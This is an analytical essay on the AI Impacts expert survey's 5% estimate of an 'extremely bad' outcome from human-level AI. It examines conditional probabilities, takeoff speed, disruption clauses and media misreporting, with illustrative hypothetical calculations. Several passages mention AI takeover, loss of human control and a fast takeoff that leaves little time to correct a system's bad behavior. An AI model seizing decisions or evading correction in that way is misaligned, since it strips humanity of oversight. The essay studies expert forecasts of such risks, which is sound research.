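Neither effect is large enough to explain a figure of 10%. If the risk given HLMI is 5%, futures with HLMI can add at most 5 points to the total, however certain or early HLMI is. The rest would have to come from AI that falls short of HLMI. More likely, many respondents didn't derive one answer from the other. The size of the regional gap may also be misleading, because a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, as happened with the loss-of-control question.

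Comparing regions is a poor way to test whether early dates cause higher risk estimates, since researchers educated on different continents differ in many ways besides their dates. But the regional differences do affect how well the sample represents the field, because people in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the people AI Impacts contacted overall. Grace infers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a perfectly representative survey would find AI to be "sooner and more risky". That correction would apply to the dates and the extinction questions, but would barely change the 5% on the impact question, where the regions agree.

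### What researchers expect after HLMI

Takeoff speed is easier to put into the formula than arrival date because AI Impacts asked about it on the same assumption as the impact question. Two of its questions begin with the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point, so the answers are already conditional on H and can serve as weights without conversion.

AI Impacts asked respondents for the chance of two developments within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. One was that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence. The other was that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The table gives the 2023 medians.

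| What happens after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, e.g. tenfold | 20% | 80% | 298 |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% | 282 |

Most respondents thus expected enormous changes within a generation of HLMI, but thought these were unlikely to come almost immediately. AI Impacts also let machines qualify as "vastly better" by being vastly cheaper, which makes the standard looser than it sounds. An HLMI system that did everyone's job at a thousandth of the cost would count, even if its work were only slightly better than a person's.

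AI Impacts asked another 299 respondents a third question, about the argument for a fast takeoff. The argument describes a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. It says this could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. When asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, 29% chose one of the two "likely" options, 24% "about even chance" and 47% one of the two "unlikely" options.

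Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight. From 2016 to 2023, the medians on all three questions stayed the same, except that the chance of vastly better machines within 30 years rose from 50% to 60%. Over that period, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 14 years earlier but did not expect a noticeably faster takeoff once it arrives.

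### Averaging over speeds

With S standing for a takeoff speed, the formula has the same shape as before:

P(B | H) = sum over all S of P(S | H) × P(B | H and S).

A takeoff is fast here if technological progress speeds up tenfold within two years of HLMI, and slow otherwise. Suppose a researcher gives a fast takeoff the median chance of 20%, and puts the risk at 20% if takeoff is fast and 1.25% if it is slow. The average risk is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 4% + 1% = 5% again.

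Four-fifths of this researcher's extinction estimate comes from a fast takeoff, which he or she considers unlikely. The overall 5% is a quarter of the risk in a fast takeoff and four times the risk in a slow one, so it doesn't describe either well. If new evidence raised the researcher's estimated chance of a fast takeoff to 50%, the answer would more than double, to 10.6%. If it lowered that chance to 5%, the answer would fall to about 2.2%.

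"Slow" here covers a wide range of outcomes. Someone who gave both median answers to the question about technological progress would give a 60% chance that the tenfold speed-up comes between two and thirty years after HLMI, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. The 1.25% might be a weighted average of 1.5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

A fast takeoff seems more dangerous to many people because it leaves little time to notice and correct a system's bad behavior. Lawmakers would have no time to respond, and whoever had the first HLMI could gain an overwhelming lead. But a researcher could also see more danger in a slow takeoff. Over thirty years, many companies and governments would build their own HLMI, competition might push them to hand over more and more decisions to it, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster. The published results don't show how common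 each view is, because Grace and colleagues don't report how the speed answers compare with the impact answers.

### When date and speed go together

A respondent who thinks both date and speed matter has to consider them jointly, because their overall extinction risk depends on how likely an early arrival and a fast takeoff are to occur together. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving early and a 20% chance of being followed by a fast takeoff. They put the risk of extinction at 21% if both happen and 1% otherwise.

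If date and speed are independent, the dangerous combination has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The overall risk is then 0.06 × 21% + 0.94 × 1%, or 2.2%. But suppose takeoff can be fast only if HLMI arrives early, perhaps because early arrival would mean AI research was easy to automate. The combination then has a probability of 20%, and the overall risk is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1%, or 5%.

The chances of early arrival and of a fast takeoff are the same in both cases, and so is the risk attached to each kind of future. The answer more than doubles only because the overlap between early arrival and fast takeoff differs. Fast takeoffs could instead be tied to late arrival, because by then there may be enough computing power for HLMI's owners to run billions of copies immediately. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about takeoff speed without fixing an arrival date, so even someone with all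 the individual answers couldn't reconstruct the overlap.

Survey designers could avoid much of this averaging by stating the circumstances in the question. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried something similar in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the pilot, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, forecast how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change if particular developments occurred. Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, but ESPAI could use the same approach by asking one random group to rate HLMI that arrives in 2035 and another to rate HLMI that arrives in 2075. Comparing their answers would show whether researchers think the date matters.

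### Why the 2023 answers age

The 2023 answers are averages over the wide range of dates that respondents then thought plausible. According to Adamczewski's figures for the original combined forecast, HLMI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Someone who accepted that forecast was mostly rating futures in which people had decades to prepare.

The pace of AI research has changed since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Over 11 weeks, METR's team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about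 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

In late 2026, the 50% date of 2047 was about 21 years away. If all the progress still needed for HLMI came twice as fast as respondents had assumed, it would take about 10 years, and the 50% date would move to around 2037. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, which would put the date anywhere from 2045 to 2034. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, which would put the date at about 2041.

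These dates are probably too early as a correction to the 2023 forecast. Some respondents will already have expected AI to speed up AI research. HLMI also requires machines that can do every manual job cheaply, and faster progress on well-defined computer tasks may not carry over to robots. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

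The finding is also relevant to takeoff speed. The argument for an intelligence explosion begins with AI systems that do nearly all research and development, and AI at Anthropic is already producing a weaker form of the same feedback well before HLMI. This could make a fast takeoff more likely, since it shows that the feedback works in practice. But part of the acceleration could also be over by the time HLMI arrives, which would make the change afterwards less abrupt.

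The passing of time has a smaller effect in the other direction. In 2023, respondents had to allow for HLMI arriving within three years, and it has not arrived. Suppose Anna gave 10 of her 30 percentage points for arrival before 2040 to the years up to the end of 2026. Once those years pass without HLMI, she should remove the 10 points and scale up the rest, which leaves 22% for the remaining years before 2040, 44% for the middle period and 33% for the last. If she changed nothing else, her answer would drop from 5% to 4.2%.

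Anna would then have to weigh this against the news that AI research is speeding up, and would probably end up well above 5%. Clara would probably end up below 5%, and Ben would have no reason to change his answer. To update the survey's 5%, we would need to know how many respondents think like each of them.

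## Does the "no major disruption" clause cover the extinction question?

As worded, the "no major disruption" clause doesn't cover the extinction question. It tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but it is part of the question about when HLMI will exist and opens with "For the purposes of this question". AI Impacts doesn't repeat it in the impact question or in any of the extinction questions.

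Applied literally, the clause would also make the impact question absurd, because a respondent who assumed that human scientific activity continues forever would have to give extinction no chance. Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so most probably didn't read the question that way.

But respondents could have carried over a milder version of the clause, by assuming that science runs smoothly until HLMI exists and then judging what happens afterwards. In an earlier example, a researcher put the risk at 3% if science carries on undisturbed and 23% if a major war disrupts it. The researcher answered the impact question with 5%, but would answer 3% under the milder version of the clause.

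### Who had read the clause

The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has seven parts. In the first, respondents estimated when either HLMI or FAOL would arrive, and only the HLMI version contained the clause. The second part was about takeoff speed, and the third was the impact question. AI Impacts kept this order in 2022 and put the new extinction questions near the end, just before the questions about respondents' backgrounds.

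The page with the impact question repeats the full definition of HLMI, including the jury member example, but not the "no major disruption" clause. Respondents who had forecast when HLMI would arrive had read that clause two parts earlier, while those who had forecast FAOL never saw it.

AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023. According to its post on methods, extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and half of the respondents had already answered questions about more everyday risks, such as misinformation. The timing questions probably still came first, as in both earlier rounds.

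If so, about seven in ten respondents had read the clause before they rated the impact of HLMI. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The split was similar in 2022, at 461 to 202.

### What the clause removes from the timing forecast

The clause lets AI researchers forecast technical progress without also forecasting events such as a nuclear war, a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, or an economic collapse that ends most research funding. They can also leave out catastrophes caused by AI weaker than HLMI, because the clause covers disruption from any source. They still have to account for ordinary delays, such as a technical problem that takes thirty years to solve.

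AI Impacts includes the "no major disruption" condition when it reports the dates. Grace and colleagues introduce the 2047 forecast in their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted", and AI Impacts attached a similar note to its 2022 forecast. The 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is therefore also a conditional probability, but its condition is different from that of the 5%.

Removing the condition takes two more numbers, which the survey doesn't provide. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing seriously disrupts science before 2047, and a 20% chance that HLMI arrives by then if something does. The overall chance of HLMI by 2047 is

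0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 40% + 4% = 44%.

The correction is small because serious disruption is unlikely in this example and doesn't always prevent HLMI. Someone who expected a world war in the 2030s would make a much larger correction.

### Can the clause explain the late dates for FAOL?

The clause might help explain the 69-year gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL. People who estimated a date for FAOL had to allow for wars and pandemics, which should have made their dates later.

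But the clause can't explain most of the gap. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests about 30% by 2037. It gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. If the two terms describe the same event and the clause is the only difference between the questions, disruption has to explain the drop from 30% to 10%.

For the clause to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding disruption at 10/30, or one-third, even if HLMI could never arrive in a disrupted world. They would therefore have to expect a two-thirds chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years of the survey. If HLMI could sometimes arrive despite the disruption, they would have to think disruption even more likely. Hardly anyone holds such a view, so most of the gap must have another cause.

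### Is a ban a disruption?

The clause clearly rules out wars and pandemics, but it is much less clear whether it rules out a deliberate decision to stop building advanced AI. "Human scientific activity" could mean science as a whole or the research that leads to HLMI. "Negative" could mean that the disruption slows science or is bad for the world.

If one company paused training its most capable models for two weeks, few people would call that a major disruption to science. But if every leading lab agreed to stop for ten years, AI research would slow enormously while biologists and physicists carried on as before.

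A law could raise the same problem. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could delay HLMI for longer than many wars would, but its supporters would see it as protecting humanity and might not consider it "negative".

Respondents in 2023 had reason to consider a pause, because a widely signed open letter had called for one that March. How they interpreted the clause could have changed their answers considerably. The next table divides the futures up to 2047 into three groups, with invented numbers that add up to the same 44% as before.

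| What happens before 2047 | Probability | Chance of HLMI by 2047 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a ban nor a disaster | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| A lasting ban or pause, but no disaster | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| A war, pandemic or collapse | 20% | 20% | 4% |

A researcher with these beliefs who doesn't count a ban as a disruption leaves out only the last row. The first two rows cover 80% of all futures, and 40% of all futures are in those rows and have HLMI by 2047, so the researcher answers 40/80, or 50%. If the researcher does count a ban as a disruption, only the first row is left and the answer is 65%.

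The correction to the published forecast also depends on what respondents left out. If they left out disasters but not bans, someone with the beliefs in the table should correct their 50% to 44%, as above. If they left out bans too, the undisturbed futures make up only 60% of the total. HLMI arrives by 2047 in 12.5% of the remaining futures (5 of 40 percentage points), so the corrected figure is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 35%.

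AI Impacts could have avoided this problem by saying in the question whether laws and agreements count. It invited a random fraction of respondents to comment on how they had interpreted the timing question, and such comments would be the most direct evidence of what people left out.

People who read the impact question as written don't face this difficulty. The question doesn't contain the clause, so a ban that delays HLMI is one of the circumstances in which HLMI might eventually arrive. Respondents should include that case in their estimates, and might well think that HLMI built after a long pause would be safer.

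### Why the timing and impact answers can't be multiplied

For several reasons, it is wrong to calculate a 2.5% risk of extinction by 2047 by multiplying the survey's two best-known numbers: a 50% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome once it exists.

The 50% assumes that science continues without major disruption, while the 5% doesn't. Using the corrected 44% would fix this mismatch and lower the product to 2.2%, but the other problems are more serious.

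The 5% is also an average over every date on which HLMI might arrive, including dates long after 2047. The calculation needs the risk for HLMI that arrives by 2047, which could be very different. In the earlier example, Anna thought early arrival was dangerous. She gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 12% risk of an extremely bad outcome if it did, so her chance of both is 0.3 × 12%, or 3.6%. Multiplying 30% by her overall answer of 5% would give only 1.5%. Clara thought early HLMI was safer and put its risk at 2%, so the correct figure for her is 0.6%, but using 5% instead would again give 1.5%.

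Even if the risk figure were right for early arrival, the product would be the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and has an extremely bad impact at any time afterwards, not the chance of a catastrophe by 2047. The impact question is about the long run, so HLMI that arrived in 2045 and caused a catastrophe in 2120 would count. "Extremely bad" also includes outcomes other than extinction.

The size of these errors depends on beliefs that the survey didn't measure. Each row in the next table covers only some of the futures from the row above. The 44% is the corrected figure, and the other shares are invented.

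| Condition | Share of futures kept | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI arrives by 2047 | 44% | 44% |
| Its long-run impact is extremely bad | 10% | 4.4% |
| The extremely bad impact is human extinction | 50% | 2.2% |
| The extinction happens by 2047 | 25% | 0.55% |

The result is less than a quarter of 2.5%, even though this person thinks early HLMI is twice as dangerous as the survey's median answer suggests. The last step lowers the figure so much because the average arrival date for HLMI in this group would be well before 2047 for some people but only shortly before it for others, and an extremely bad outcome might take decades to unfold. That step would barely lower the figure for somebody who expected HLMI in 2030 and thought any catastrophe would follow within a year or two.

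The 0.55% is also not the whole risk of extinction from AI by 2047, because it leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI.

The 100-year question is a better starting point for estimating the risk by a given date. It doesn't assume HLMI and has no disruption clause, so its answers don't need to be multiplied by the probability of either condition. Its median in 2023 was 5%, but that is for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2123. AI Impacts did not ask about a nearer date, and dividing the 5% by four to estimate the risk over 25 years would assume that the risk is spread evenly over the century.

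### Testing whether respondents carried the clause over

AI Impacts assigned the HLMI and FAOL timing questions at random, so its data can help show whether the clause affected answers to the impact question. Everyone in the 2023 survey received the impact question, but only the people asked when HLMI would arrive had seen the clause. If many of them kept assuming no major disruption to science, and if they thought disruption would make HLMI more dangerous, they should have given lower probabilities to an extremely bad outcome than the FAOL group did.

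AI Impacts says that a respondent's assignment at one stage of the survey was uncorrelated with their assignment at the next, except that people kept the same format for all their timing questions. The HLMI and FAOL groups should therefore have received the same mix of other questions, as well as being alike in age, nationality and prior opinions, which makes it easier to compare their answers.

The groups are also large enough to reveal a substantial effect. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, of 15 percentage points. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their means is

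√(15² / 1,714 + 15² / 774) ≈ 0.65 percentage points.

A difference of about 1.3 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance. If everyone in the HLMI group lowered their answer from 5% to 3% because of the clause, the test would easily detect the change. If only a third of them did, the means would differ by about 0.7 points, and the test could miss it.

No published analysis appears to report this comparison. Grace and colleagues compare impact answers by region, seniority, workplace and how much people had thought about the subject, but not by which timing question respondents received. Other researchers could run the test on the public data.

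A difference between the groups would still not prove that the clause caused it. The FAOL group had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They might have been gloomier about AI because they had just thought about so many people losing their jobs, which is unrelated to wars or pandemics.

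The other group had also just given much later dates than the HLMI group. If respondents share Anna's view that early HLMI is more dangerous, the HLMI group's earlier dates would raise its risk estimates while the clause lowered them. The two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference between the groups wouldn't prove that respondents had ignored the clause.

Comparing the two timing formats described earlier would help separate these effects, because everyone who estimated when HLMI would arrive read the clause, whichever format they received. If both formats led to the same impact answers, the dates would be less likely to explain any difference between the HLMI and FAOL groups.

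A cleaner experiment would change only the clause. AI Impacts could ask half of the respondents the current impact question and ask the other half the same question with an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted until HLMI exists. In 2023, it ran a similar test on its question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers.

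## Which outcomes count as "extremely bad"?

AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome but did not define the term, so respondents had to decide for themselves which other outcomes counted.

Some respondents may have counted only outcomes about as terrible as extinction. Others may have taken extinction as the worst case and also counted much less severe outcomes. The example at the other end of the scale, "rapid growth in human flourishing", gives some support to the wider reading because it is fairly mild. Humanity arguably saw such growth in the twentieth century.

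### Outcomes short of extinction

Several kinds of future in which humanity survives could plausibly qualify:

- A government uses HLMI to watch everybody and crush every revolt, and never loses power.
- Machines take over all important decisions, and people can never take them back.
- A war or an engineered virus kills billions of people, but the survivors rebuild.
- Machines do nearly all the work, and most people permanently lose their income and bargaining power.

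In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% of respondents saw reason for "substantial" or "extreme" concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations in the next thirty years. 47% said the same about automation leaving most people economically powerless.

Mass death is also much easier to cause than extinction. Even launching all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, according to a Scientific American article on whether AI could kill everyone. A respondent who was thinking of nuclear war may therefore not have meant literal extinction.

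Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* reports on a forecasting project that asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction at 3%, and the chance of it causing events that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. If "extremely bad" included every disaster on that scale, extinction would account for only a quarter of the probability for someone with those views.

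Respondents could even disagree about whether a given future is bad. Suppose two researchers each see a 10% chance that machines will permanently run the world and keep people healthy, rich and safe. One considers the loss of self-government a catastrophe and puts the 10% under "extremely bad", while the other puts it under "extremely good". Their probabilities for "extremely bad" then differ by ten percentage points, even though their forecasts are the same.

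### The border with "on balance bad"

The neighboring option, "on balance bad", came with no example. Its median in 2023 was 15%, compared with 5% for "extremely bad", so where respondents drew the line between the two could greatly affect the "extremely bad" figure. For example, if a researcher gave the median answer to both options and 5 of the 15 percentage points under "on balance bad" were for a lasting dictatorship, counting the dictatorship as "extremely bad" instead would raise that option from 5% to 10%.

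Adding the averages for the two options gives a figure that doesn't depend on where the line between them falls. The total was 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes the 2022 figure as the weight researchers put on AI making the world "markedly worse".

The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% between the two rounds. If respondents had only become stricter about what counts as extreme, the mean for "on balance bad" should have risen by about five points. It rose by one, so stricter judgments probably explain little of the fall.

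Other surveys give respondents a threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks listed a more than 10% chance each of causing such an outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. COVID-19 passed both thresholds without threatening humanity's survival. An ESPAI respondent who counted outcomes of that size as "extremely bad" would give a far higher answer than one who counted only the end of humanity.

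### What "overall impact" means

AI Impacts asked about the overall impact of HLMI, so respondents had to weigh the harm against the good. Suppose HLMI cures cancer and ends poverty, but terrorists use it to kill ten million people. A respondent could call the killings a terrible disaster and still judge the overall impact to be good. The chance that HLMI causes a catastrophe could therefore be much higher than the 5% chance of an extremely bad overall impact.

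Harm counts as an impact of HLMI only if HLMI helps to cause it, which is hard to judge when a disaster has several causes. For example, two countries might fight a nuclear war because each feared the other would use HLMI first. To decide how much of the damage to attribute to HLMI, a respondent would have to imagine how the rivalry would have gone without it.

AI Impacts didn't specify how the harm would come about either, so accidents, deliberate misuse and machines pursuing their own goals all count. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it emphasizes speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Leaving this open was reasonable, because an estimate of the total risk has to cover every mechanism. But two people who both answered 5% may have been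 imagining unrelated disasters.

### What "in the long run" means

The phrase "in the long run" sets no deadline, and it also affects which outcomes count as extremely bad. If a virus designed by HLMI killed half of humanity in 2060, the population might recover by 2200 and then prosper for thousands of years. A respondent who took the long run to mean millennia could rate that future as good on balance, while one thinking of the next fifty years would probably call it extremely bad.

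Humanity could recover from some disasters, but not from extinction or permanent tyranny. Taking "in the long run" seriously therefore shifts the category toward permanent harm, which gives some support to AI Impacts' view of what respondents had in mind.

### The case for extinction-level harm

In 2022, AI Impacts added questions about extinction, and the median answers were close to the median for the impact question. Grace therefore guessed in the AI Impacts post that "a lot of" the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was for disasters on the level of human extinction. Grace and colleagues later wrote that the similar answers "might suggest" that extinction or similarly severe disempowerment made up "the bulk" of what respondents imagined.

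In the FAQ, AI Impacts lists this as one of the survey's main limitations. Grace writes that it is "not entirely clear" which extremely bad outcomes the experts imagine. The extinction questions include severe disempowerment because AI Impacts wanted to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

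Grace sees some evidence that this share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their write-in answers, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues than about extinction. She adds that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

Another survey seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence about how people divided up their 5%. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London reports asking over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% prioritized existential risks. However, a researcher can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still see a 5% chance of extinction.

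The FAQ is consistent with the article, because most of the probability could be for extinction and disempowerment together, even if little of it is for extinction alone.

### What similar medians can show

At least half of the researchers who received the any-cause question gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of 5% or more, so the 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes does not mean that researchers were thinking only of job losses or fake news.

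But we can't use similar medians to separate the risk of extinction from the risk of disempowerment. The next table shows three imaginary researchers who are sure that HLMI will exist and see no danger from weaker AI.

| | Literal extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Answer to the impact question | Answer to the any-cause question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Elena | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
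| Farid | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% | 5% |

David considers extinction 45 times as likely as Farid does, yet they give identical answers to both questions.

Even when the two medians are similar, lesser disasters could make up a large share of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. Suppose five people answer the impact question with 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 30% and, in the same order, answer the any-cause question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 6% and 8%. Both medians are 5%, but the averages are 11.8% and 4.4%, so more than 60% of the total probability these people put on extremely bad outcomes is for something other than extinction or disempowerment.

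In the real data, the mean is instead higher on the any-cause question. The different answer formats may be part of the reason, so it isn't safe to subtract one answer from the other. For example, if asking for a single probability doubled people's answers, the comparable median for extinction and disempowerment would be 2.5%, and half of the 5% could be for other outcomes.

The extinction questions also leave some cases unclear. Under a permanent dictatorship, almost everyone would lose all political power, but the dictator would still be human, so respondents could disagree about whether this would disempower "the human species".

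The similar medians therefore only modestly support AI Impacts' guess about extinction-level harm, and they don't support any figure for literal extinction. AI Impacts could get such a figure by asking respondents to divide their "extremely bad" probability among extinction, permanent disempowerment and everything else.

### How the figure becomes "a 5% chance of extinction"

News coverage of the 2023 survey often left out every outcome except extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording is closest to the survey's loss-of-control question, but the median answer to that question was 10%, and it too included disempowerment.

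IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports an "average estimate of 5%" for future AI advances causing human extinction. The phrase "future AI advances" comes from the any-cause question, which did not assume HLMI, so the article was right not to mention that assumption. But it omits disempowerment, which the question also covered, and calls the 5% an average when it was the median.

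The Independent's headline, *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, mentions only extinction, but the article's text adds "or other extremely bad outcomes". The article wrongly says that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of such outcomes. The survey found that 48% of optimists gave a chance of at least 5%, as did 58% of all respondents.

Some writers also mistake the probability for a share of people. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome in the 2016 survey was 5%, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* says that 5% of the experts "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome".

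An accurate sentence about the impact question would be:

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers were asked to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the overall long-run impact on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Some campaigners against advanced AI keep the qualifications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It quotes the option with its "e.g." and states that the figure is conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes the option correctly for the 2022 survey but omits the condition.

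The any-cause question gives a figure closer to extinction, but a citation of it should include the words about disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question in full and gives both the median and the mean. A shorter option is "existential risk", which usually covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the term for the answers that 241 language models gave to the same question.

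## Did respondents take the condition as it was meant?

An accurate description of the 5% has to mention that respondents were asked to assume HLMI will exist, but some of them may not have done so. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist, and lowers their answer because of that doubt, has given an unconditional probability in reply to a conditional question. No published evidence shows directly how often this happened. Indirect evidence suggests that many respondents read the survey's definitions loosely, but that ignoring the assumption probably changed the 5% only a little.

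### What AI Impacts tested

AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that test respondents took the survey "while talking aloud to us about what they think the questions mean". This is a good way to find out whether people keep an assumption in mind, because someone who says "we'll never get there, so 1%" has clearly dropped the assumption of human-level AI.

Grace describes the method in one sentence and doesn't say how many people tested the survey, what they said or which questions AI Impacts changed afterwards. On its page about the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also mentions several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, and Grace and colleagues add that some interviewees were AI researchers. But those interviews were for questions new in 2023, and the impact question had been in the survey since 2016. People who took the whole survey aloud presumably reached the impact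 question, but AI Impacts has published nothing about how they handled the assumption of human-level AI.

The doubts AI Impacts has raised about the impact question concern the outcome. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the outcome's levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect".

### Misreadings elsewhere in the survey

Some respondents certainly misread other questions. In one version of the timing questions, respondents gave the chance that a milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. That chance can't fall as the deadline gets later, but Grace and colleagues discarded falling probabilities from 206 of 2,752 people in 2023, or about 7%. Some of these people gave answers that added up to 100%, as if AI Impacts had asked them to divide the probability among three periods.

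Another set of questions is closer to the impact question because it also asked people to suppose something. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that AI research had received half as much funding over the past decade, or half as much effort from researchers, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the questions. Taken literally, an answer of 100% means that halving the funding would have stopped AI progress completely.

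A respondent who misread the impact question would leave no such trace. The survey software accepted only valid answers, and someone who ignored the assumption could still enter five numbers that added up to 100%. The instructions didn't encourage long reflection either. On the first page of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked them to "just give us your current best guesses".

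### Higher answers without the assumption

The extinction questions are an indirect test of whether respondents took the condition as it was meant. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more on the extinction questions, compared with 38% on the impact question. One might expect the reverse, because the extinction questions don't assume HLMI and name a narrower outcome than "extremely bad".

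Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 70% chance of ever existing, answers the impact question with 5% and answers the any-cause question with 10%. Futures with HLMI contribute 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5 percentage points, to the 10%. The other 6.5 points come from the 30% of futures without HLMI, so the researcher must put the risk of an AI catastrophe in those futures at 6.5 / 30, or about 22%, which is more than four times the 5% risk with HLMI.

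The next table repeats the calculation for other values of P(H), keeping the two answers at 5% and 10%.

| P(H) | Risk from futures with HLMI | Risk still to explain | Required risk if HLMI never exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 5.25% | 105% |

The last row is impossible, since no risk can exceed 100%. A person who is 95% sure of HLMI can't hold both opinions if the two questions cover the same outcomes.

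A higher answer to the any-cause question than to the impact question may be consistent, even if HLMI is certain to come. For example, someone who would welcome a permanent takeover by benevolent machines might see a 5% chance of it, and another 5% chance that AI kills everyone. They should then answer 5% on the impact question and 10% on the any-cause question. Harm from weaker AI before HLMI arrives could also widen the gap.

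Respondents may also have changed their minds during the survey. The extinction questions came at the end, and by then about half of the respondents had read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI could give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. AI Impacts chose these readers at random, so comparing the two halves' extinction answers would show whether the argument raised the probabilities people gave. The answer format also differed.

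Even if some respondents ignored the assumption of HLMI, that alone can't explain why the answers about extinction were higher than the answers to the other question. If everyone had ignored it, both sets of answers would have been unconditional probabilities, and those for extinction should have been equal or lower because extinction is the narrower outcome.

### Comparing each person's two answers

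Group totals don't show how individuals answered, but individual answers can be compared because almost everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered both the impact question and an extinction question. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent", meaning that the medians were similar. They don't report how often the same person's answers were consistent. Adamczewski's reanalysis covers only timing, though AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that anyone can use his code on the data. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a person-by-person comparison.

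For most people, a pair of answers wouldn't show whether they took the condition as it was meant. Answers of 5% on the impact question and 10% on the any-cause question are consistent with any P(H) up to about 94.7%, and the survey has no question about P(H).

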